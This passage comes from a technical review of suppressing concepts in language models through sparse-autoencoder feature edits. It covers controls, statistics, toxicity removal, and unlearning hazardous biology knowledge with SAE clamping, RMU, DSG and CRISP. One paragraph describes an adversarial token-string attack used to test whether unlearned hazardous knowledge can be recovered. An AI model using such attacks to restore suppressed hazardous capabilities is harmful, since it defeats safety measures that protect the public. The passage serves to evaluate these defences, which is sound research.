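$$\text{length ratio}=\sqrt{1+\frac{p^2}{h^2}},\qquad \text{cosine}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+p^2/h^2}}$$

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector. With $p=1{,}000$ and $h=840$, the formulas give 1.56 and 0.64. The measured values were 1.58 and 0.64 for the random pushes, and 1.50 and 0.64 for the three features.

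To test whether any three features would do, they chose five other sets from the same SAE. These features were active on practical answers but had nothing to do with the philosophical vocabulary, and each set produced a push of almost the same length as the original three. The table compares all of these edits, with the loop and length rules in the fourth column:

| Edit to Qwen | Answers | Placeholder text | Flagged as loops or too short | Diversity ratio |
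|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three features, 500 each | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone, 1,000 | 90 | 1 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, 1,000 | 2,400 | 6 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three, 500 each | 360 | 0 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The random pushes show that the size of the push doesn't explain the placeholder text. The real gap is probably wider than the counts indicate, because three of the six flagged answers from random pushes contained only ordinary abbreviations, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The model also usually still did the task under random pushes. In an earlier run with five directions, 31 of 40 recipes still had a proper structure and mentioned olive oil or tomato.

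Removing other sets of three content features did not empty the recipe. However, the loop detector flagged more answers for every one of these sets than for the original three, and for one set it flagged more than half. So the placeholder text is specific to the original features, but damage in general is not. Random pushes also cut Qwen's vocabulary diversity by a third, as much as removing the philosophy feature alone, so the drop in diversity by itself gives little reason to attribute the damage to that feature.

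On Llama, the choice of direction mattered much more. These results are for practical prompts:

| Edit to Llama | Answers | Length of the push | Flagged as loops or too short | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, 10 each | 24 | 17.9 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| One of them, 10 | 30 | 10 | 0% | 0.80 |
| One of them, 17.9 | 24 | 17.9 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Five random directions, 17.9 | 120 | 17.9 | 0% | 0.90 |

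Pushes along feature directions ruined the text, while random pushes of the same length barely affected it. The table also shows why the lengths have to match. With 10 subtracted per feature, removing three features did far more damage than removing one, but most of that difference came from the size of the push, because a single feature subtracted at 17.9 did about as much damage as all three. On Qwen, the three features together produced more placeholder text than a single feature at a similar size (7 cases against 1), but this difference is much less certain than the one between features and random directions.

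### Controls for a removal study

Matched random pushes suit constant subtraction. A study of any kind of removal needs a similar set of checks:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The SAE in place with no feature removed | Whether the SAE itself damages the text |
| An equal number of random features removed, or a random push of equal length | Whether any edit of this size would have the same effect |
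| Prompts unrelated to the concept | Whether the removal affects other writing |
| Confidence intervals that treat each prompt as a unit | Whether the result depends on a few prompts |

The first control matters most when the code discards the reconstruction error.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) shows why the next two controls belong together. Hardy and Padó looked for SAE features that detect bad grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not, across 13 grammatical phenomena. In each of six models, they selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences. They then ran the model three times: with the SAE in place and nothing removed, with the selected features set to zero, and with an equal number of random features set to zero.

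If the selected features really detect bad grammar, removing them should have three results:

1. Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and by more than when random features are removed.
2. The probability of grammatical sentences hardly changes, and no more than with random features.
3. The gain for ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones is larger than with random features.

The first condition was easy to meet. In two of the Gemma models, it held for all 13 phenomena in at least one layer. The second condition usually was not met. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, removing 15 selected features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while removing random features lowered it by 0.02. But removing the selected features also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so the features affected both kinds of sentence almost equally.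 Only one phenomenon in one model met all three conditions with statistically significant results.

Comparison with a random set of features can therefore show that the chosen features matter, but not that they matter only for the concept. Testing that requires text without the concept. The grammar experiment measured the probability of fixed sentences, but the same reasoning applies to generated text. If removing profanity features makes complaints and recipes equally clumsy, a comparison with random features would confirm that removing the profanity features caused the damage, but it wouldn't show which kinds of text are affected.

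The random features also have to be comparable to the removed ones. A set drawn from the whole dictionary would consist mostly of inactive features, and zeroing those would make almost any removal look powerful by comparison. Hardy and Padó drew theirs only from features whose activation differed between the two kinds of sentence. Matching the random features to the removed ones by how active they are would be stricter. For constant subtraction, the match should be on the length of the subtracted vector instead. Many random sets are better than one, since a single set could be unusually harmful or harmless.

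### Allowing for texts that share a prompt

Twelve answers to the same question tell us less than single answers to 12 questions, because some questions nearly always draw a disclaimer and others rarely do. If answers to one prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ texts in groups of $m$ are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent texts. With 96 answers in groups of 12 and a correlation of 0.2, that is only 30.

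A prompt-level bootstrap accounts for this without an estimate of $\rho$. From the eight prompts, a program draws eight at random, allowing repeats, and takes all 12 answers for each. It calculates the disclaimer rate for this sample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these rates gives the interval.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that 87.5 per cent of unedited Qwen answers contained a disclaimer, with an interval of 79.4–92.7 per cent if all 96 answers are treated as independent. Resampling the prompts widens the interval to 77.1–96.9 per cent. They also report that 8.3 per cent of answers still used philosophical vocabulary after the subtraction of 1,000. Resampling widens the interval for this figure from 4.3–15.6 per cent to 0–20.8 per cent. Even the wider intervals are rough, because there are only eight prompts to resample.

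The same problem affects the placeholder result. The published interval for 7 of 72 answers, 4.8 to 18.7 per cent, treats the answers as independent, but they come from only six prompts, and one prompt accounts for four of the seven cases. Comparing answers to the same prompt is safer. For the soup recipe, removing the three features produced placeholder text in 4 of 12 answers, while removing random directions did so in 2 of 400. This is convincing evidence of an effect on this one prompt, but estimating how often the problem occurs in recipes generally would require testing many recipes. Using 72 different prompts with one answer each would be more informative than using six prompts with 12 answers each.

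### SAE features and ordinary steering vectors

Sweeps also let researchers test whether an SAE is worth using by comparing its features with steering vectors computed directly from examples of a concept. Makelov, Monson and Adebayo made an early comparison in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Controlling Open-Ended Text Generation*, a 2024 workshop paper. They used very small language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They automatically built steering vectors for concepts in the stories, then looked for SAE features with similar effects. In a significant number of cases, a single feature gave a better trade-off between steering success and coherence than the steering vector.

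Later results on larger models were less favourable. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) steered Gemma-2-2B as it continued the words "I think", and plotted ratings of behaviour and coherence against steering strength. On a task about London, neither the SAE feature nor an ordinary CAA vector made the model mention London, even at high strengths. The paper's own method, which builds a vector to produce a chosen change in SAE features, worked well on that task. The SAE was therefore useful for designing the steering vector, although its own decoder direction steered the model poorly.

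Choosing features better, as Arad and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen did, closed much of the gap between SAEs and other methods on AxBench, but SAEs still did worse than prompting the model for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

Those tests all add a concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, also tested suppression, using directions learned from pairs of responses with and without a concept. For a direction $w$, their training method, RePS, uses this edit to suppress the concept:

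$$x'=x-\frac{\max(0,\;x\cdot w)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

RePS suppresses a concept with a projection that acts only where the activation vector points towards that concept, so it avoids the needless changes that constant subtraction makes. On the larger Gemma-3 models, it suppressed concepts better than vectors trained simply to imitate example responses, and on Gemma-2 the two were about equal. It also withstood prompts designed to make the model mention the concept anyway, which often defeated a plain instruction to avoid it, so editing activations has a practical advantage over prompting. But the suppression tests used learned directions, not SAE features, so they don't show which gives the better trade-off curve for removal.

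## Removing toxicity: a worked case

Goyal and colleagues tried to remove toxicity using SAE features, and they measured toxicity, fluency and general ability in the same experiment. Their prompts were 1,199 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. These came from the subset most likely to lead to toxic continuations. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B continued each prompt for up to 20 tokens under greedy decoding. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and the toxicity figures are averages of these scores.

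The researchers also scored the texts from one setting with Perspective API, another toxicity classifier. The two classifiers' scores had a rank correlation of 0.91, so the results probably don't depend much on the choice of classifier. Both classifiers may score garbled text as harmless, so the researchers also had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of 250 continuations per setting. They tested the model's general ability on seven benchmarks.

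The comparison covered the SAE edits and five other methods: a prompt asking for non-toxic text, fine-tuning, LM-Steer (which learns a linear change to the model's word vectors), ProFS (which removes toxic directions from the weights), and direct preference optimization, or DPO (which trains the model to prefer the harmless text in each of many pairs). Prompting was unlikely to work because neither model had been trained to follow instructions.

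### Zeroing the features

Zeroing the features lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, with only a moderate effect on fluency. DPO removed more toxicity in both models, and so did LM-Steer in Gemma.

The effect is small and the damage mild probably because the features are rarely active. When Goyal and colleagues ran ordinary batches of text through the SAEs, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the activations of their best layer-10 features were above zero. Zeroing such a feature therefore leaves almost every vector in ordinary text unchanged. The feature must be active more often on toxic prompts, but probably not at every token where the model is about to produce a swear word.

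### Constant subtraction

Subtracting a single feature at every token removed far more toxicity. In GPT-2, the best feature in layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and 2.5, where 1 is the feature's maximum activation. But from a strength of 1.5 upwards, the judge gave almost every GPT-2 text a 0 for fluency, so the near-zero toxicity was measured on text that was almost all unusable. At a strength of 0.5, fluency was about the same as without an edit.

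Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, and its fluency ratings stayed roughly stable. At strengths of 1.5 and above, constant subtraction beat all five other methods in this model. These results are the paper's best evidence that removing a feature can strongly suppress a concept without ruining the sentences.

The result depends on choosing the right feature. These figures are for features picked from those active on the most tokens of profane text. When Goyal and colleagues instead picked from the features with the highest peak activation, the best one in Gemma's layer 10 had no effect up to a strength of 1 and left toxicity at 0.32 at a strength of 2.5. The best one in layer 20 did nearly as well as before, leaving toxicity at 0.12. Since the layer 10 feature did reduce toxicity somewhat, the unedited model must score above 0.32. The features picked by token count therefore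 cut toxicity by more than 0.21, compared with at most 0.08 for zeroing.

The same SAEs also worked on Gemma-2-2B-it, the version trained to follow instructions, although they were trained on the base model's activations. Its toxicity was 0.31 before editing. Edits at layer 10 lowered it by between 0.03 and 0.13, and edits at layer 20 lowered it by between 0.06 and 0.19.

### Conditional subtraction

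The conditional versions differ in which features they subtract as well as in where they act. The per-input version subtracts only the most active of the features that pass the threshold, while the per-token version subtracts all of them.

In GPT-2, per-token subtraction left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input subtraction did. Both removed less toxicity than constant subtraction but kept many more texts at least partly fluent at high strengths. In Gemma, both removed nearly as much toxicity as constant subtraction. Per-token subtraction worked better at layer 20 and per-input subtraction at layer 10. Fluency mostly stayed steady, but clearly more texts scored 0 with per-input subtraction at layer 20 and a strength of 2.5.

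Conditional edits are mainly meant to leave harmless writing unchanged, but this experiment hardly tests whether they do. All the prompts were chosen to provoke toxicity, and the benchmarks covered only zeroing and constant subtraction. Running the same edits on recipes or business letters would show how much harmless writing each version changes.

The paper defines the threshold as a tenth of the feature's maximum activation and reports that raising the setting from 0.1 to 0.9 made no significant difference. This is surprising if the setting is a fraction of the maximum, because very few tokens should pass at 0.9. The result would make sense if the code compares the activation directly with 0.1 or 0.9. Anyone copying the method would need to check which comparison the code makes.

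Goyal and colleagues also tested whether Gemma-2-2B-it could still discuss toxic language under per-token subtraction. They asked it about the history of a swear word and why slurs do harm, and read the answers themselves. The model answered much as it had before, but cut short or altered some of the offensive words, as they wanted. The check covers only a few questions, and the published answers are mostly single sentences.

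### Why GPT-2 broke and Gemma did not

Gemma's benchmark accuracy held up, as GPT-2's did, even at a strength of 2.5. Its largest drop was about 2 per cent, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Goyal and colleagues attribute GPT-2's incoherence mainly to trouble choosing replacement words, not to lost knowledge.

Stable accuracy is weak evidence that the main difficulty is finding substitutes for swear words, and the conditional results count against that explanation. If it were right, conditional subtraction should cause much the same damage, because it forces the same substitutions. Yet it broke far fewer GPT-2 texts, which suggests that much of the damage came from edits at tokens unrelated to toxicity. The comparison isn't clean, because the conditional versions also removed less toxicity. Constant subtraction on harmless prompts would be a better test. If GPT-2 wrote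 nonsense there too, the need to replace swear words couldn't be the reason.

The paper leaves open whether the difference between the models comes from their size or their type of SAE. Gemma has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so changing its activations may disrupt it less. GPT-2's SAE uses ReLU, while Gemma's uses JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for that feature. But constant subtraction removes a fixed vector without running the encoder while the model writes, so the SAE type can matter only through that vector's direction and length.

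The vector's length, rather than model size, could explain the difference. Because the strength is a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, a strength of 2 might be a modest push in Gemma and an overwhelming one in GPT-2. Gemma can also break if the push is large enough. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted enough of a feature from Gemma-2-2B-it, no answers were left intact. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tried increasing strengths on Gemma-2-2B and found that perplexity and repetition were stable at first and then rose sharply. The sweep that ended at 2.5 may have stopped before this point. Repeating it on both models, with pushes that are the same fraction of the residual vector's length, would help separate the effect of model size from that of the push.

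### What 20 tokens can show

Gemma's steady ratings are evidence of fluency but not of coherence, because the continuations were only about one sentence long and the judge was told to ignore the wider context. The ratings would not show whether Gemma changed the subject in its second sentence or began to repeat itself after 50 words.

The short texts also limit the toxicity result. A model that doesn't swear in its first sentence may still swear in its third, particularly if the edit only made swear words less likely.

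Longer texts don't always change the results. Macocco and colleagues normally generated up to 100 tokens, and when they tried 300, the relative differences in their measures hardly changed. But they steered without SAEs, and their shorter texts were already five times as long as those of Goyal and colleagues. Generating 300 tokens from the edited Gemma and having a judge rate coherence separately would take little effort and would directly test whether length matters here.

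### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Macocco and colleagues compared three steering methods (ITI, CAA and Linear AcT) with prompting and fine-tuning. The steering methods learned from 356 toxic and 379 harmless texts from RealToxicityPrompts. Fine-tuning used 455 toxic prompts with harmless continuations. For prompting, the researchers put one of ten instructions before each test prompt, such as a request to write like a thoughtful friend or therapist. The test prompts came from a different collection, so a method couldn't succeed just by fitting its training data.

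All three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or fine-tuning, often by a wide margin, although prompting and fine-tuning were better at adding a concept. One possible reason is that a request to avoid something also mentions it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The advantage was smaller in instruction-tuned models, the kind people mostly use. Steering also became less effective as the Qwen models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

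The ranking covers only toxicity, because the paper's fluency ratings come from the experiment on adding concepts. Macocco and colleagues also excluded the toxicity texts from their main comparison of repetition and perplexity, because the test prompts already made the writing monotonous and unnatural. Some of steering's advantage could therefore come from broken text that the judge scored as harmless.

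Goyal and colleagues likewise found that a safety prompt and ordinary fine-tuning did no better than zeroing, the weakest of the SAE edits. Only DPO and LM-Steer beat it. Macocco and colleagues didn't test preference training such as DPO, which was the stronger alternative. The claim that steering beats fine-tuning therefore holds for light fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, and both teams used short, simple prompts.

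### Editing only some of the tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues tested whether constant subtraction needs to act at every token. They combined the ten features with the highest contrast scores into one direction and applied the edit at a random share of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The texts ran to 128 tokens. In Llama, editing half the tokens kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. In Gemma, the reduction levelled off as the share grew:

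| Chance of editing each token | Fall in Gemma's toxicity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.122 |
| 30% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0.237 |
| 70% | 0.252 |
| 90% | 0.263 |

Perplexity and repetition kept rising with the share of tokens edited, so the last edits made the text worse and did little to reduce toxicity. In both models, editing about half the tokens or fewer was enough to beat a long, carefully written safety prompt.

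This also helps to explain the weak results of per-token subtraction in GPT-2. Per-token subtraction can miss the token just before a swear word, whereas a random rule set to 50 per cent edits that token half the time. The random rule needs no threshold, but it edits harmless text as often as toxic text.

All these runs used three safeguards. The code restored each edited vector to its original length, limited how far it extended along the toxic direction, and made tokens that had already appeared less likely. In a test on Gemma, switching the safeguards on cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds. The third safeguard suppresses repetition directly, so a low repetition score is weaker evidence that the edit did no damage. Eshraghi and colleagues measured quality with GPT-2's perplexity and counts of repeated phrases, without a judge model or human ratings.

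### Larger models

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) edited several layers at once in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their method finds pairs of features in neighbouring SAE layers that are active on the same toxic texts and have similar decoder directions. At each layer, it averages the directions of the chosen features and subtracts the average.

The experiments tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half toxic and half harmless. The strength reported for each method is the one that reduced toxicity most while keeping perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal level. The table shows some of the methods. ITI had no strength that met the conditions on Llama.

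| Method | Gemma: fall in toxicity | Gemma: perplexity ratio | Llama: fall in toxicity | Llama: perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.053 | 1.27 | 0.110 | 0.80 |
| CAA at several layers | 0.070 | 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.83 |
| ITI | 0.119 | 1.12 | – | – |
| SAE steering at one layer (SAE-SSV) | 0.044 | 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.34 |
| CircuitSteer | 0.113 | 1.32 | 0.128 | 0.51 |

On Llama, which can follow instructions, a prompt to write politely did almost as well as the best SAE method. The gap of 0.018 is far smaller than the uncertainty, since the lower 95 per cent bound for CircuitSteer's reduction in toxicity is 0.067. The evidence that steering beats prompting is therefore strongest for base models.

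Some of the perplexity ratios are suspiciously low. In another Llama run, CircuitSteer's ratio was 0.12, so the edited text had about an eighth of the normal perplexity. Repetition would cause this, and a lower limit of 0.01 would let most repetitive text through. However, the models sampled at a high temperature, so a few very improbable texts from the unedited model could instead have raised its average perplexity and lowered the ratio. Reporting the median perplexity and a count of repeated phrases would show which explanation is right.

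Besides measuring perplexity, Saadatinia and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rate fluency, with instructions that mention smooth transitions between sentences. CAA's largest reductions in toxicity came only with sharp drops in fluency, while CircuitSteer preserved more fluency. In one example, after an insulting prompt about a woman, the steered Llama wrote that she "should report herself to HR and check her biases before judging others", which fits the prompt well. But the ratings still miss some problems. In a Gemma example, an angry complaint about links to a website became a passage about "six homes being given to families", and the fluency score rose from 0.62 to 1.20 even though the new text has little to do with the complaint.

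On harmless prompts, CircuitSteer raised Gemma's median perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4, while two versions of single-layer CAA raised it to 41.8 and 46.0. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 23.6 to 22.0 per cent in Gemma and from 82.4 to 80.0 per cent in Llama. GSM8K accuracy is better evidence about writing than a multiple-choice score, because a model that lost track of its reasoning partway through a solution would usually get the answer wrong, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could write a coherent story or letter.

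The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave the clearest reductions. At four increasing strengths, toxicity fell by 0.212, 0.344, 0.419 and 0.451, while perplexity stayed between 0.90 and 1.01 times its normal level. Its SAEs were TopK, so a large reduction doesn't depend on JumpReLU. Perplexity this close to normal makes a general collapse unlikely, although a mixture of loops and gibberish could average out to the same figure. The paper gives no fluency ratings for this model.

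CAA, which needs no SAE, achieved 0.417 on Qwen at the strongest setting when applied at several layers, so the SAE added little to the suppression. Liu and colleagues found that SAEs helped more on Llama-2-7B. Without an edit, 62.8 per cent of its outputs passed their toxicity test. CAA raised this to 67.9 per cent, and SAE methods raised it to between 72.3 and 85.3 per cent, depending on how the features were chosen. On Gemma-2-2B, CAA reached 70.8 per cent and the SAE methods between 71.3 and 75.5. The fluency score barely changed in either model, but it is based only on short sequences of words, so it can't show whether the less toxic text made sense.

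## Removing knowledge of a subject: a worked case

Goyal and colleagues tried to keep certain language out of a model's text. Other researchers have tried to stop models from answering questions about hazardous biology, which is harder because a model can express the same fact in many ways. They mostly measured success with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark, so there is much less evidence about how the models write afterwards.

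### One feature and one question

Farrell and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-it, which correctly answers 44 per cent of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma-2B-it and 522 for a newer model, Gemma-2-2B-it.

For the case study, the researchers chose a feature from layer 9 of 18 that is active on text about natural selection. They clamped it only where it was active while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats.

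| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the right answer keeps a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | The right answer starts to lose probability to one of the wrong ones |
| −20 | The wrong answer has a probability above 0.99 |

Changing the answer took a negative clamp almost twice as large as the feature's highest activation on the WMDP text, which was about 11. Clamping the feature hardly raised the model's loss on ordinary web text, and the model's accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until the clamp went beyond −30.

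The clamp made the model answer wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders of the answer options. With other features and questions, the number of orders answered wrongly ranged from 2 to 24. The clamped model gave a wrong answer a high probability, whereas a model that had only lost the fact should have given the four options similar probabilities. The clamp may therefore have replaced the fact with a falsehood instead of deleting it.

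### Ten features or more, compared with fine-tuning

One feature covers only a small part of biology, so Farrell and colleagues next clamped 10, 20 or 50 features in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B-it. They excluded features that were active on more than about 1 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia articles, then chose the remaining features that were active on the most tokens of hazardous text.

The researchers compared the results with those of representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model. RMU trains the model to turn hazardous text into large activation vectors that point in a random direction, so that later layers can't use them. It also trains the model to keep the vectors for ordinary text close to what they were.

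Clamping SAE features and RMU could remove a similar amount of knowledge. Clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated questions more than RMU did, but raised the loss on web text less. Clamping 10 features raised the loss less than clamping 20 or 50. Farrell and colleagues concluded that clamping's side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's, and that either SAEs or the methods for intervening on them would have to improve a lot. They suggested trying wider SAEs. Hatua and colleagues later studied dictionary size, but only for knowledge of invented authors, and left WMDP to future work.

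They also tested whether the direction of the push matters. They still used the biology features to detect when to act, but pushed the vector along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma-2-2B-it, this removed much less knowledge and raised the loss more. In Gemma-2B-it, the random directions worked as well as those of the biology features. The biology features in that model may have served mainly to detect when to act, and any large push may have been enough to spoil the answer.

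Lower accuracy on WMDP doesn't always mean less knowledge of biology, because some of the questions can be answered without it. The longest option is correct in 42 per cent of the questions. Gemma-2B-it answered 39 of its 172 questions correctly, whatever order the options were in, even when the question itself was missing. A clamp that disrupted this kind of guessing would appear to have removed knowledge. Tests on unrelated questions might not reveal the problem, because the biology features are mostly inactive on them.

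The RMU version of Gemma-2B-it chose option A for 62 per cent of questions, compared with 25 per cent for the original. This suggests that RMU disrupted how the model answers as well as what it knows. Farrell and colleagues mention looking at some free-text completions but give no scores for them, so their results don't show whether either model could still write about biology.

### A test in which zeroing seemed to work

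The small Harry Potter project mentioned earlier, a forum post, seems to contradict the finding that zeroing is ineffective. It zeroed one feature at a time in Gemma-2-2B and had the model continue prompts that hinted at the books. GPT-4 then rated how much each continuation revealed about the books. The table gives the average rating, from 0 to 1, and the model's loss on ordinary web text.

| Feature set to zero | Familiarity with Harry Potter | Loss on web text |
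|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 2.44 |
| One in layer 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 |
| One in layer 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 |
| One in the last layer | 0.012 | 2.77 |

Familiarity fell by about 95 per cent in every case, but the loss on web text rose suspiciously far. A Harry Potter feature is inactive on nearly all web pages, so zeroing it should hardly affect the loss. Yet the smallest increase was 0.33, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity of almost 40 per cent.

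Leaving out the reconstruction error could explain this. The project ran its SAEs with SAELens, a code library. According to SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the user has to switch on an error term to preserve the model's original behaviour, and the guide's example of ablating a feature leaves it off. When Farrell and colleagues replaced Gemma-2-2B's vector with an SAE's reconstruction without changing any features, the loss on web text rose by 0.86.

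If the project left the error out, familiarity may have fallen because the model was writing worse in general. The results fit this explanation, since three features in three different layers had almost the same effect. Neuronpedia labels the layer 3 feature as being about Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, although it is also active on "Harry Potter". The unedited model also scored only 0.177, and its continuations were not very good.

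The project doesn't report a run with the SAE in place and no feature zeroed, which would show whether the result came from the zeroing or from the SAE itself. Without that run, the result is weak evidence that zeroing can remove a subject. Zeroing may still work better for some subjects than others. A series of novels has distinctive names that a single feature might cover, while biology is spread over many features.

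### Clamping only when the subject comes up

Two papers from 2025 describe attempts to reduce the side effects by making the clamp more selective. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) clamps features at layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B. One of its methods, Clamp Prime, raises the activation threshold for clamping to slightly above zero. The best setting for this method clamped five features about viruses and disease to −300.

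The other method, Refusal Clamp, uses ten features only as a trigger. If any of them activates above 0.05, the code clamps a different feature to −500. Neuronpedia associates that feature with refusing requests, so the negative value pushes the model away from refusal. The method therefore probably doesn't work by making the model decline to answer.

| Method | Hazardous biology (%) | General questions (%) | Combined score |
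|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

The combined score multiplies the share of general knowledge that the model keeps by the share of hazardous knowledge that it loses, counting only accuracy above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With Refusal Clamp, the model kept 88 per cent of its general knowledge and lost 94 per cent of its hazardous knowledge, for a score of 0.823. This is higher than RMU's score, even though the model lost no general knowledge with RMU.

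The score also doesn't measure the quality of the text. Khoriaty and colleagues looked at written answers to just one question, as part of a test of whether an attacker could recover the knowledge. A program searched for a string of tokens that, when added to the question, would make the model answer correctly. Under this attack, the unedited model wrote about *E. coli* and viral RNA, while the RMU and Refusal Clamp versions both wrote gibberish. Khoriaty and colleagues count this as resistance to the attack. The gibberish also suggests that the best-scoring setting may have left the model unable to write about the subject at all, although one question with a strange string attached can't show how often this happens.

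Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, base the decision on the whole input. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), first finds features whose average squared activation is much higher on hazardous papers than on Wikipedia text. It keeps the 20 that are most active on the hazardous papers. For an input $x$, it then calculates

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\text{number of tokens where any of the 20 features is active}}{\text{number of tokens in }x}$$

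The threshold is the value of $\rho$ that only 5 per cent of Wikipedia passages exceed. If an input's $\rho$ exceeds the threshold, DSG clamps all 20 features to −500 at every token. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A 40-token question with 12 tokens that activate biology features has a $\rho$ of 0.3, so DSG clamps the features throughout. A 40-token complaint about a hospital might have four such tokens and a $\rho$ of 0.1, so DSG would leave it unedited. Farrell and colleagues' method would clamp features at those four tokens.

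Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on the 522 questions that Gemma-2-2B-it reliably gets right. They also used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates the model's answers in short general conversations.

| Method | Hazardous questions still right (%) | Unrelated questions still right (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
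| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 7.21 |
| DSG | 29.6 | 99.3 | 7.78 |

They chose each method's setting using its scores on these same questions, so all the results may look slightly better than they should. Still, the gap between DSG and the other methods is large. A further experiment suggests that much of the gain in precision comes from the threshold. Strongly clamping the same kind of features without the threshold also removed the knowledge, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated questions.

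The MT-Bench scores show that DSG leaves ordinary conversation intact, but they provide little evidence about its effect on writing about biology. Most general conversations shouldn't pass the threshold, so the judge was mainly rating the unedited model. That also makes it hard to see why the score rose by 0.42, which is more than twice the variation between runs. The paper doesn't explain the increase.

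The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they don't show whether the model could still answer harmless biology questions. This gap matters even more for a version of DSG that needs no example texts. That version uses the 20 features that Neuronpedia returns for the search term "Biology", whose labels mostly describe biological processes and research in general. It also beat RMU on the hazardous questions, but a clamp triggered by such features could easily affect the model's answer to a school pupil's question about cells.

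When DSG acts, the text probably suffers badly. If 20 directions are at right angles to each other, clamping each to −500 moves the vector by at least $500\sqrt{20}\approx2{,}236$. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted only 400 from one feature in the same model, and none of its answers stayed intact. They edited a different layer, so the comparison is rough, but DSG moves the vector more than five times as far. The model's answers to harmless biology questions that pass the threshold are therefore worth reading.

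The paper's other test, MUSE, does use generated text. It measures how closely a model's continuations and answers match news articles or books it was supposed to forget. For the Harry Potter books, DSG reduced the knowledge score from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score on a fan encyclopedia about the same books rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The encyclopedia result is impressive because the two sources are so similar. The drop in the book score is harder to interpret, since gibberish would also fail to match the books.

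### Changing the weights with CRISP

Ashuach and colleagues built the suppression into the model's weights, so there is no clamp to switch off. (Fine-tuning can still bring knowledge back. When Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on the WMDP questions, it quickly relearned the answers.)

The CRISP method compares feature activations on 5,000 abstracts of advanced virology papers with those on 5,000 general biology abstracts. At each chosen layer, it picks the features that are active on many more tokens of the virology text, then keeps those whose total activation there is at least three times as high as on the general text. Finally, it trains a small set of added weights to minimise a weighted sum of three losses.

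**The unlearning loss** lowers the chosen features on the virology text. With $S$ for the set of chosen features and $z_{i,t}$ for the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}=\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{virology}}\;\mathbb{E}_{i\in S}\big[z_{i,t}+\lambda c_t\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the average activation of all the SAE's features at that token, and $\lambda$ was 30 for Gemma and 40 for Llama. As written, the loss also falls when features outside the chosen set become less active. Suppose 80 of 16,000 features are active with an average strength of 10. Then $c_t$ is 0.05, and with $\lambda=30$ the second term adds 1.5 to the loss. The training might therefore weaken features that the model needs for grammar or style when it writes about viruses, though nobody has tested this.

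**The retention loss** keeps the model's vectors for general biology close to those of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{general biology}}\big\lVert x_t^{\text{new}}-x_t^{\text{original}}\big\rVert_2^2$$

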